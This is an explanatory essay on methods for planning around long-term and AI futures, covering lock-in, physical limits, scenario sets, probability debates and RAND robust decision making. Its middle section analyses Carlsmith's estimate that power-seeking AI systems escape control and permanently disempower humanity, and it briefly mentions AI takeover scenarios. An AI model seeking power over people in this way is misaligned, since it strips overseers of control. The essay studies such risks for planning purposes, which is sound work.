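No past institution has come close to a hazard of 1 in 14,400. Leaders die, their successors want different things, and each generation reinterprets what the founders meant. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of decay. An institution could store a detailed digital record of its values and run its affairs with AI systems that don't age. It could regularly compare those systems with the original and replace any that had changed. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years,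 and plausibly trillions, if no outside force could overpower it.

The part about storage is easy to believe. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being damaged. If the institution compares them every year and restores the version that at least two copies share, it loses the original only when two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about

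3 × 0.001² = 0.0003%

or 1 in 333,000 a year. With five copies it is about one in 100 million. This calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A design flaw shared by every copy, or sabotage by whoever does the comparing, would break it. Keeping a text intact also doesn't ensure that AI systems will go on interpreting it in the same way, which is close to Tegmark's unsolved problem of how an AI keeps its goals as it becomes smarter.

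In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that he had no in-depth report to rely on, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap, but it mainly addresses whether lock-in is feasible rather than how likely it is.

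The condition about outside forces is probably the hardest to satisfy. A single dominant power could meet it, but several competing powers would have to keep each other in check for the whole period. Tegmark doubts that such a balance between superintelligences could last for millennia. The economist Robin Hanson, one of Baum's co-authors, objects in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that this is little more than intuition. He says related systems do not usually merge into one, and that a slow historical trend towards larger-scale coordination does little to show that a single AI will quickly take over. Neither of them estimates how likely a balance is to fail in a given year. Even a small yearly chance can be enough to make a balance unlikely to last 10,000 years, so Tegmark's view is easier to defend, but Hanson is right that this doesn't show the balance would fail soon.

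Hanson also points out that evolution will continue, and will tend to remove people who don't prioritize passing on their genes. Competing institutions would face similar pressure. Values that reduce their growth or military strength would become less common unless something stopped the competition. Lock-in therefore seems to require either values that happen to be competitive or an end to competition.

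*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists challenges that a very rapid jump in AI ability would bring. They include takeover by AI, takeover by the people who control superintelligence, new destructive technologies, and the setting of new norms and laws. People might have to deal with these challenges within a few years, and if lock-in is possible, the results could last for millennia.

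A small model shows why the horizon doesn't help here. Suppose that a temporary world has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct and a 0.2% chance of entering a good state that it never leaves. After 10,000 years, the chance that it is still temporary is about 1 in 11 trillion. The chance that it went extinct is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 33%

Another 90,000 years would not change that figure, but halving the extinction hazard at the start would reduce it to 20%. A long horizon can show that the world will leave its present state, but not which permanent state will replace it. That may depend on small differences in the early years.

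### What physics allows

Planners can also use physics to narrow the far future. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark argues that the long term is in some ways easier to analyse than the short term, because the ultimate limits on what is possible depend only on the laws of physics and not on what people happen to know today. Bostrom makes a related point about a traveller. It may be hard to predict where she will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

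Tegmark starts from the point where technology has advanced as far as physics permits. Anything a civilisation might want to make is then just matter in a particular arrangement. The civilisation can't use its matter any better, so to do more it has to expand into space and get more matter. Physics also limits progress before that point. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, 36 orders of magnitude more than Tegmark's own machine. That difference is only about 120 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, computers would reach the limit in about 240 years.

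This rules out a large group of futures. Computing power per kilogram cannot double every two years for 10,000 years, because growth at that rate has to stop within the first 3% of that period. Expansion through space is limited too. In one of Tegmark's examples, probes take 20 years to travel ten light-years and another ten years to build the next generation of probes, so the settled region grows at a third of the speed of light. After 10,000 years it would reach about 3,300 light-years in each direction, a small part of the galaxy.

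These are upper bounds, and planners who expect the future to come near them must also assume that someone wants to do more and that nobody stops them. Tegmark's argument includes this assumption in the phrase about doing more. Bostrom states a similar one in his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, provided that research doesn't effectively stop. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

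Competition makes the assumption about ambition more plausible. If ten groups are content to stay at home and one expands, that one will eventually own most of the settled matter. But a locked-in world government that opposed expansion could prevent this for as long as it lasted.

Physics may also be incomplete. In 1862, Lord Kelvin, who did not know about nuclear fusion, argued that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The speed-of-light limit seems much more secure than his estimate, since it doesn't depend on having listed every source of energy. Practical limits may be far tighter than theoretical ones. Tegmark also describes a computer that stores one bit per atom and performs 5 × 10^40 operations a second, which is ten orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit.

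### A thousand years of technology in ten scenarios

Astronomers have often assumed that civilisations keep growing. In 1964, Nikolai Kardashev calculated that if humanity's energy use grew by 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's output after 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion stars after 5,800. Reaching that many stars in 5,800 years would require travelling faster than light, because the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across.

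Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, wanted a wider range of futures to guide the search for technosignatures, signs of technology that astronomers could detect on other planets. They used morphological analysis to describe the Earth's technology and society 1,000 years from now. Present-day ideologies may not last that long, so they chose very general values that should still apply. Their first set of dimensions covers society:

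- Economy: most resources are scarce, or most are practically unlimited.
- Politics: one actor rules, a few do, everyone does, or nobody does.
- Social structure: hierarchical or distributed.

These give 16 configurations and 20 pairs of values. The researchers asked Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to describe what each pair would mean and to argue for and against its consistency. They then scored each pair themselves from 0 to 3. They say the model saved considerable time but made some errors that they had to correct. They rejected the eight pairs that scored below 2, which left three configurations.

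A second set of five dimensions describes technology, including where in space most of it is and whether anyone plans its development. The set has 360 configurations and 113 pairs. The team was stricter here and kept only pairs with the top score, which removed 50 of the pairs. They then checked which societies fit which technologies and merged similar results.

| Stage | Scenarios left |
| --- | --- |
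| All combinations (16 × 360) | 5,760 |
| After judging pairs (3 × 11) | 33 |
| After matching societies with technologies | 16 |
| After merging similar technologies | 10 |

The ten scenarios fall into three groups by the kind of society they describe. Only one scenario, *Big Brother is Watching*, has a single ruler, an autocrat who rations scarce resources.

In four scenarios, a few actors rule a hierarchical society with scarce resources. In *Wild West*, powers compete fiercely and build cities on the Moon and Mars. In *Living with the Land*, people have returned to subsistence and simple tools. In *Sword of Damocles*, a civilisation depends on fragile nanoscale engineering. In *Ouroboros*, oligarchs gain power after an AI catastrophe and prepare for the next collapse.

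In the other five, political power is shared and resources are plentiful. In *Golden Age*, technology stays modest and Earth remains at the centre. In *Transhumanism*, the biosphere is redesigned and Mars is made habitable. In *Restoration*, simple technology is used to repair the damage from a collapse. In *Deus Ex Machina*, sentient AI leaves Earth and builds huge structures across the solar system. In *Out of Eden*, opponents of technology keep a pristine Earth and its supporters live in space.

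The pair judgements removed every society that combines plenty with rule by one or a few actors. This seems hard to justify, because Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario is such a society, and if superintelligence can produce abundance, its owners might keep power and still give everyone else a comfortable life. Lock-in also makes this one of the most important futures to consider. The stricter standard for technology is debatable too. The team notes that a smaller set would make the later analysis easier, but this is a practical reason to prefer a smaller set, not evidence that the rejected worlds could not exist.

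The study also excludes extinction by assumption, along with worlds in the middle of a major turning point. This suits its aim of describing working civilisations that astronomers might detect. The ten scenarios therefore show what a surviving civilisation could look like after 1,000 years, but not whether one will survive.

Three of the ten scenarios have stable technology with no growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one swings between growth and collapse, and four keep growing. Only one grows fast enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion. A long future can therefore be consistent without the ambition that Tegmark's argument assumes.

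Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that up to nine of the scenarios could last much longer than 1,000 years. This is a judgement about consistency, since they don't estimate hazard rates. A world with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would have a 37% chance of lasting the 1,000 years their study covers, but almost no chance of lasting through Tegmark's longer horizon.

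## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Some planners go beyond hazard rates and put a probability on each scenario so they can drop the unlikely ones. Others refuse, and the two sides have argued for decades. Supporters of probabilities think scenarios without them can't guide spending. Opponents think AI involves deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities or how the system works. They think any number would be unfounded, and that readers would use it to ignore everything except the most likely scenario.

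### The case for numbers and the case against

Suppose a government could spend $10 million on a defence that would certainly stop an AI-enabled attack costing $1 billion. The spending pays for itself if the attack has more than a 1% chance of happening. A vivid scenario of the attack doesn't help with this choice if it leaves open whether the chance is 0.01% or 10%.

Climate scientists have publicly debated whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the next year that policymakers would have to guess the probabilities themselves, though the experts who built the scenarios knew more. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated measurement, while future emissions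 depend on choices that people have yet to make.

Schneider seems to have been right about the users. Although the scenarios in a newer set had no probabilities attached, many later studies singled out a very high-emissions one and treated it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, also writing in *Nature*, called this misleading because the scenario required increasingly implausible growth in coal use.

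The Centre for Future Generations left likelihoods out of its five AI scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the set as an aid to decisions under deep uncertainty.

But the centre did estimate how well AI would do in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills on which a strong reference solution scores 1. For the end of 2025, its estimate for Take-off, the fastest of the five scenarios, was 1.21. This was also the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. On this measure, forecasters therefore thought Take-off was as likely to be too slow as too fast, which is useful for policymakers to know and can't be seen from the scenarios alone.

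### What detail does to probability

The probability that a whole story comes true is

P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × ... × P(An given all the earlier details)

If a story has 20 details, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, though experiments show that people often think it does.

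Almost every published scenario is very improbable by this standard, but this is a weak objection, because nobody expects every event in a scenario such as Take-off to happen as written. A planner who asks for "the probability of Take-off" normally means the probability of a future broadly like it, which requires deciding what counts as similar. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, an update published in June 2026, warns that the future may combine elements of all its scenarios. If so, the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

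Dropping scenarios below a fixed probability causes a related problem, because the result depends on how finely planners divide the future. The Centre for Future Generations started with 512 configurations. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.2%, and a 1% cut-off would remove them all. The 210 left after its exclusions would have about 0.5% each, so they would all be removed too. If those 210 were merged into ten equally likely narratives, each narrative would have a probability of 10% and none would be removed.

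Anyone can therefore exclude an unwelcome future by splitting it into enough versions. A better rule limits the total probability that planners may discard. With a limit of 5%, they could drop 25 of the 512 equally likely configurations. If each configuration were split into two equally likely versions, they could drop about 50, which would have about the same total probability. Planners still need probabilities to apply this rule, and they may want to keep an unlikely future if its consequences would be severe.

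Opponents of numbers are right to worry about a focus on the likeliest case. Suppose each of the centre's nine questions is independent and has a 60% chance of the answer yes. The single most likely configuration is then nine yeses, but its probability is

0.6^9 ≈ 1%

A government that prepared only for the most probable configuration would have a 99% chance of getting at least one answer wrong. This is a reason to look at the whole distribution, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are useless.

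### Carlsmith's six steps

An event tree starts from the present and splits at each uncertain event. Each branch has a probability that assumes the earlier branches on its path have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2070. His argument concerns AI systems that can plan, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. The table gives his six premises and the chance that each is the first to fail.

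| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Chance that the chain stops here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
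| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 8.1% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 0.3% |
| All six hold | | 5.1% |

The last column adds up to 100%, so the tree also works as a set of seven scenarios. A planner who dropped those under 10% would lose the catastrophe, which is the reason for drawing the tree, and keep only three scenarios, all of which end before any power-seeking system does serious damage.

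Carlsmith doesn't have much confidence in the total. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks they communicate his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to disagree with him productively.

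Carlsmith collected reviews in which other people put their own probabilities on the premises, and their results differed widely. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall probability was 0.00002%, while that of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more than 77%. Averaging these figures would not give a measurement of the risk. But the tree does show which premises the reviewers disagree about, and simply asking them whether AI is dangerous would not.

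### Do long chains make risks look small?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three problems of this kind.

One problem with multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises is that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If someone never goes above 90% for a premise, an argument with six premises can get at most 53%, and one with twenty at most 12%, however good the evidence is. The result therefore depends partly on how many steps the author chose to write down.

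People also find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier premises had come true. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, controlling AI is hard and each of five things goes wrong with a probability of 90%. In the other it is easy, and each goes wrong with a probability of 10%. Seen separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives

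0.5^5 ≈ 3%

The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%

The first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so once it has happened, the second has a probability of 82%, and the later ones have about 90%. Someone who leaves them all at 50% will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly ten. Carlsmith's method is valid because his probabilities are supposed to be conditional on the earlier premises, but he, or anyone else, may not be able to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened.

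The third problem is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, people might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. This makes the product a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe that Carlsmith has in mind. He would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

To check for these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This suggests his estimates are consistent, but he had already spent a long time thinking in six steps, and he doubts that the exercise removes much bias. He also defends long chains of premises, because a short argument or a direct guess can hide how many separate things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many conditions.

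Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks the figure is much too low. He is more inclined to see many routes to catastrophe than one long path to it. The same arithmetic then applies to safety. If avoiding catastrophe required six things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. Breaking a problem into steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety, so it is worth doing the calculation both ways.

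Carlsmith also has doubts that point towards a lower number. He sees the whole picture as "a very specific way things could go", and thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are unusually worried about AI.

### Dividing up all the outcomes

An alternative is to start from a list of outcomes that exclude one another and together cover everything. For 2070, a simple version might be:

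- nobody has built highly capable AI
- people have built it, and there has been no catastrophe
- there has been a catastrophe because people lost control of AI
- there has been a catastrophe because of how people used AI, such as in a war

These probabilities have to add up to 100%. The list also includes dangers that Carlsmith deliberately leaves out, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. Each probability covers every route to its outcome, including routes that nobody has described.

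However, an estimate for a broad category comes with little reasoning that others can check. Planners also have to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a nuclear war started by an AI system that nobody controls. The two methods fit together fairly well, with the list setting each category's total probability and a tree inside the category explaining it.

Many lists of AI risks do not have this structure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest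 chance, 21.5%.

The 24 risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapons risk. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If they always happened together, it would be 10%. The survey's results are therefore useful for comparing risks but of little use for estimating the chance that no catastrophe happens.

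The definition of a catastrophe also matters. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would qualify. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would have met the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues point out that the 10% line is only a reference level, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

The experts answered again, assuming that governments and companies adopt pragmatic safety measures. Only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power. All 24 were still above 5%. Planners will probably find the difference between the two sets of answers more useful than either set alone, because it suggests where action would help.

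### Combining scenarios with forecasts

Several researchers have tried to combine the benefits of scenarios and forecasts by attaching forecasts to parts of scenarios. In RAND's review of AGI (artificial general intelligence) forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which are about how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. They argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

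Suppose forecasters think there is a 40% chance that AI will automate more than half of AI research by 2030. They put the risk of a later catastrophe at 8% if this happens and 3% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate should then be

0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5%

The question is informative because either answer would change the risk estimate. If the risk were 5% with either answer, there would be no reason to track the question.

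The Forecasting Research Institute turned this idea into "conditional trees", branching sets of questions chosen for how informative their answers would be. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and collected 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This is encouraging, but it relies on only eight people's predictions of how their own views would change.

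Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as estimates of a policy's effects. Countries might sign a strict AI treaty mainly after something has gone badly wrong. Forecasters could then correctly give a higher risk with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty reduces the risk. A question about a policy's effects should hold the circumstances fixed, for example by asking what would happen if governments chose by lottery whether to sign.

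Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock made a related proposal in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Scenarios cover the distant future but are too vague to score for accuracy, while good forecasters do best on precise questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest that planners write the scenarios first, work out what should happen early on in each, and then ask forecasters a cluster of questions about those events. The answers would show which scenario the world is moving towards.

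A cluster on fast AI progress might include questions about whether AI agents will complete software projects lasting several weeks, how much companies will spend on their largest training runs, and what share of AI research the agents will automate. If an event is twice as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, seeing it doubles the odds of the fast scenario. Three such events would raise even odds to 8 to 1 if they are independent within each scenario. If all three reflect one cause, such as a better chip, the odds should rise only to about 2 to 1. Designers of question clusters should therefore look for events that could happen without one another.

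Expert panels can put probabilities on whole scenarios if the question is precise enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario came closest to what had happened. On average, they gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress.

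This design deals with the problem of detail, because a scenario only has to be closer to the truth than the other two. People can also eventually score the answers. But the boundaries between scenarios depend on which ones the institute includes. If it added a fourth between moderate and rapid, the new scenario would take votes from both even if the experts' expectations stayed the same.

The panel's narrower questions can be settled sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI settled the question in November 2026, about 14 years before the deadline. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event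 happens, so the best score is 0. The more confident group gets (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04 and the other gets (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. Scores on a few dozen questions would start to show which group forecasts better, but one question is not enough.

### What AI forecasts measure so far

RAND's April 2026 review concludes that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so no one's accuracy in predicting it can be checked. It cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Skill at short-term forecasting also may not carry over to long-term questions.

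The review rates the available signals by how consistent and independent they are:

| Signal | Robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in the computing power used to train AI | High |
| Investment by technology companies | High |
| Movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continued gains from making models larger | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

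The highly rated signals measure inputs and opinions, so they are good evidence that companies are putting far more resources into AI and that forecasters have changed their minds. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This doesn't show that 2033 is right. Forecasting websites use definitions of AGI that can be checked, and these tend to be easier to meet than what most people mean by the term, so the websites' dates may be too early. Investment isn't fully independent evidence, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions.

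Publishing a probability for a scenario can also slightly change how likely that scenario is. For example, forecasting an early date for AGI may attract investment that brings it closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

Sarma and colleagues give no probabilities for their three positions on AI progress, which are that larger models will probably lead to AGI by the early 2030s, that new ideas are needed first, and that AGI probably wouldn't transform the economy quickly. They advise planners to test strategies against all three. They also recommend regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight. Tournaments are probably the best way to improve the probabilities, but forecasters need several rounds to build a track record, and on the shortest timelines in the review AGI would arrive before they had one.

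## Choosing scenarios by the decisions they test

People can often agree on a policy without agreeing on how likely each future is. Planners can start from a plan, look for futures in which it fails, and either change the plan or accept the risk. They can ignore any future that would not affect the choice, even a likely one. Removing futures as irrelevant makes sense only for a particular decision with particular options. The Centre for Future Generations removed 126 of its 512 combinations as less relevant before it had compared any policies, so it could not check whether they would have changed a choice.

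### Comparing strategies by regret

A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the score of the best available strategy in that future:

regret = best score in that future − the strategy's own score

Suppose a government is comparing three AI strategies. Strategy A assumes slow AI progress, C assumes fast progress, and B is a compromise. The table gives invented scores for each strategy in four futures, with regret in brackets.

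| Strategy | Slow 1 | Slow 2 | Fast 1 | Fast 2 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 (0) | 9 (0) | 1 (7) | 0 (7) | 7 |
| B | 6 (4) | 6 (3) | 6 (2) | 5 (2) | 4 |
| C | 3 (7) | 4 (5) | 8 (0) | 7 (0) | 7 |

B is within 4 points of the best strategy in all four futures, though it is never the best itself. This makes it the robust strategy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many scenarios.

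If the planners had already removed the two fast futures, A would win because it is the best strategy in both remaining futures. Removing only one fast future would not change the recommendation, since A still fails in the other. If they had removed the two slow futures instead, C would win. Whoever controls the list of futures can therefore get any of the three strategies recommended without changing any scores.

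In this example, wrongly keeping a future does less harm than wrongly removing one. If fast progress is impossible, a government that keeps the fast futures on its list will choose B and lose 3 or 4 points compared with A. If fast progress is possible, a government that has removed those futures will choose A and may lose 7 points.

Someone who trusts their own probabilities will often reject B. If the two slow futures are equally likely, and so are the two fast ones, B has the highest average score only when the total probability of slow progress is between about 44% and 59%. A does better above that range, and C does better below it. B is more useful to a group whose members can't agree whether the probability of slow progress is 30% or 70%.

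Regret also depends on which strategies people have proposed. Suppose someone adds a strategy D that scores 13 in the second fast future and 0 in the others. Its largest regret is 10, so it ranks third of the four strategies. But adding it raises B's largest regret to 8, so C, whose largest regret is still 7, becomes the recommended strategy. Planners should check whether their advice changes when they remove options that nobody would choose.

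### Thousands of futures at RAND

Robust decision making applies this kind of comparison to thousands of futures. It grew partly out of a dispute at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying the models offered insight, not predictions. Robust decision making uses such models without needing accurate predictions. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to find when a plan would fail, revise the plan, and test it again.

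In the best-known early example, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes asked which near-term policies would support sustainable development through the twenty-first century. Their analysis combined the actions governments could take, the uncertainties outside governments' control, the measures of success, and the relationships connecting them. To represent those relationships, they adapted Wonderland, a simple model of the economy, population and environment of a rich North and a poor South. The model had 43 uncertain inputs, including economic growth, the cost of reducing pollution, and how later generations would respond to environmental damage.

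The team used four measures of success because people disagree about what a good future is. Two covered only the North and two covered the whole world. Within each pair, one measure counted income and lifespan, and the other also counted the environment.

The first strategies simply had governments speed up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each of two regions, which gives 16 combinations. All 16 had very high regret on at least one measure across a wide range of futures. Small speed-ups did too little when the economy grew faster than technology could reduce its pollution, and large ones wasted money when the problem would have mostly gone away without them.

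A small set of scenarios would have hidden this result. The team recreated three scenarios by the Global Scenarios Group: present trends continue, society breaks down, or people's values change. A modest policy, speeding up the fall in pollution by 1 percentage point everywhere, had little or no regret in all three on all four measures, and even prevented the breakdown. But the first two scenarios, though very different as stories, had the same underlying economic growth and differed by only half a percentage point in how fast pollution per unit of output fell. With slightly different assumptions, the breakdown happened despite the policy.

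Lempert and colleagues then tried strategies that adapt. One, called No Increase, set a target of no increase in emissions intensity after 2010 and adjusted policies each year to meet it. It looked good until a computer search found its worst future, in which reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had historically. Governments kept to the target anyway, and the South's economy collapsed. On the measure covering the whole world and the environment, conditions worsened by an average of 7% a year. The best alternative improved them by 6%, so the regret was 13 points.

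The next strategy, Safety Valve, had the same target but relaxed it whenever the cost went above 1% of a region's GDP. The team sampled 5,000 combinations of inputs and kept the 2,278 that gave plausible population growth. Safety Valve had a regret of more than 2% in only 51 of them.

These 51 are about 2% of the futures, but this does not mean that Safety Valve had a 2% chance of failing. The share depends on how widely the team varied each input. The team instead calculated how likely the failures would have to be before governments should prefer the best alternative, which was a looser target that they would enforce at any cost. Each failing future would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. At exactly ten times, their combined probability would be

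(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) = 19%

People who think the probability is 1% and people who think it is 10% can both choose Safety Valve. They have to settle their disagreement only if some of them think it is above about 19%. Judging whether the probability is above that threshold is easier than asking experts for a probability for every input.

The team also asked RAND experts for surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The experts proposed a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and don't care about anything familiar to people today. None of these weakened the case for Safety Valve much. Allowing for the technological advance lowered the ratio from nearly ten to about five, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 12%.

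Whether Safety Valve is the most robust strategy depends on how robustness is defined. In a comparison of five strategies over 5,000 futures, it had lower regret in most of them, but No Increase had the lowest maximum regret. The targeted searches had given the opposite order, with a worst regret of 13 points for No Increase and 8 for Safety Valve. The worst case analysts find depends on how thoroughly they search, so it is risky to choose a strategy on that number alone.

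Lempert and colleagues did not offer Safety Valve as a real policy recommendation. Their model was very simple, and RAND staff stood in for the people whom such a policy would affect. But they make a good case for pruning late. They argue that leaving out a future that matters is worse than including some impossible ones, and that analysts can examine the decisive futures afterwards. In Safety Valve's worst future, for example, epidemics devastate the South while its leaders care nothing about human health. The team called this future perverse and said participants in a real exercise might reject it. Planners who prune late have to argue about plausibility only for the few futures that would change their choice.

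### Describing the failures

A list of 51 failing futures, each with dozens of inputs, is not much use to a minister. Scenario discovery turns such a list into a short description. Analysts label each run of the model as a failure or a success, and an algorithm looks for a few conditions that most of the failures share.

The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the top or bottom of one input's range. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs that are left. The remaining ranges form a "box", such as "AI progress is faster than X and the regulator's budget is below Y". Analysts judge a box by two numbers:

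coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

High coverage means the box misses few failures, and high density means it contains few successes. Tightening the conditions usually raises density and lowers coverage. A box with fewer conditions is easier to explain.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, gives an example modelled on work by Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert. Of its 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest (in a policy test, these would normally be the failures). The algorithm's first box restricts six inputs and contains 45 runs. All 45 are cases of interest, so the box's density is 100%, compared with 10% among all the runs. Its coverage is 45/89, or 51%. The six conditions together reliably indicate a case of interest, but a planner who watched only for them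 would miss nearly half of the cases. Analysts can loosen the conditions or look for a second box among the remaining runs.

In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) applied this approach to water management in California. They used statistical analysis of many model runs to identify the scenarios that mattered most to decision-makers' choices. This improves on the two-axis method, in which workshop participants pick the axes before anyone knows which uncertainties would make the plan fail.

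Boxes work poorly when failure depends on how two inputs compare. Suppose a plan fails whenever AI progress is faster than regulators can adapt, with both speeds on the same scale from 0 to 1 and every combination equally common. The plan fails in half of all futures. The largest box that contains only failures has progress above 0.5 and adaptation below 0.5. It holds a quarter of all futures, so its coverage is only 50%, even though the rule behind the failures is simple. An analyst who thought to use the gap between the two speeds as an input would avoid this problem.

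### Testing strategies for AI

Convergence Analysis's scenario programme, AI Clarity, has a similar aim but no computer model. Convergence Analysis planned to collect published AI scenarios and strategies, generate more scenarios by combining important factors, and develop strategies that reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. It gave priority to scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within ten years, because society would have little time to prepare. It also warned that a detailed scenario might show developers a faster route to advanced AI or attract more investment to it.

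Convergence Analysis argues for scenario planning partly on the grounds that forecasts are weak. It cites a 2019 Metaculus tournament in which forecasts about AI only narrowly beat chance, though it notes that an analysis of a different set of questions was more favourable. Poor forecasts don't show that scenario planning would lead to better decisions. A stronger argument is that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners can therefore find out which disagreements affect their choice and ask forecasters about those. The RAND team did much the same when it calculated how likely the futures in which a strategy fails would need to be to change the choice of strategy.

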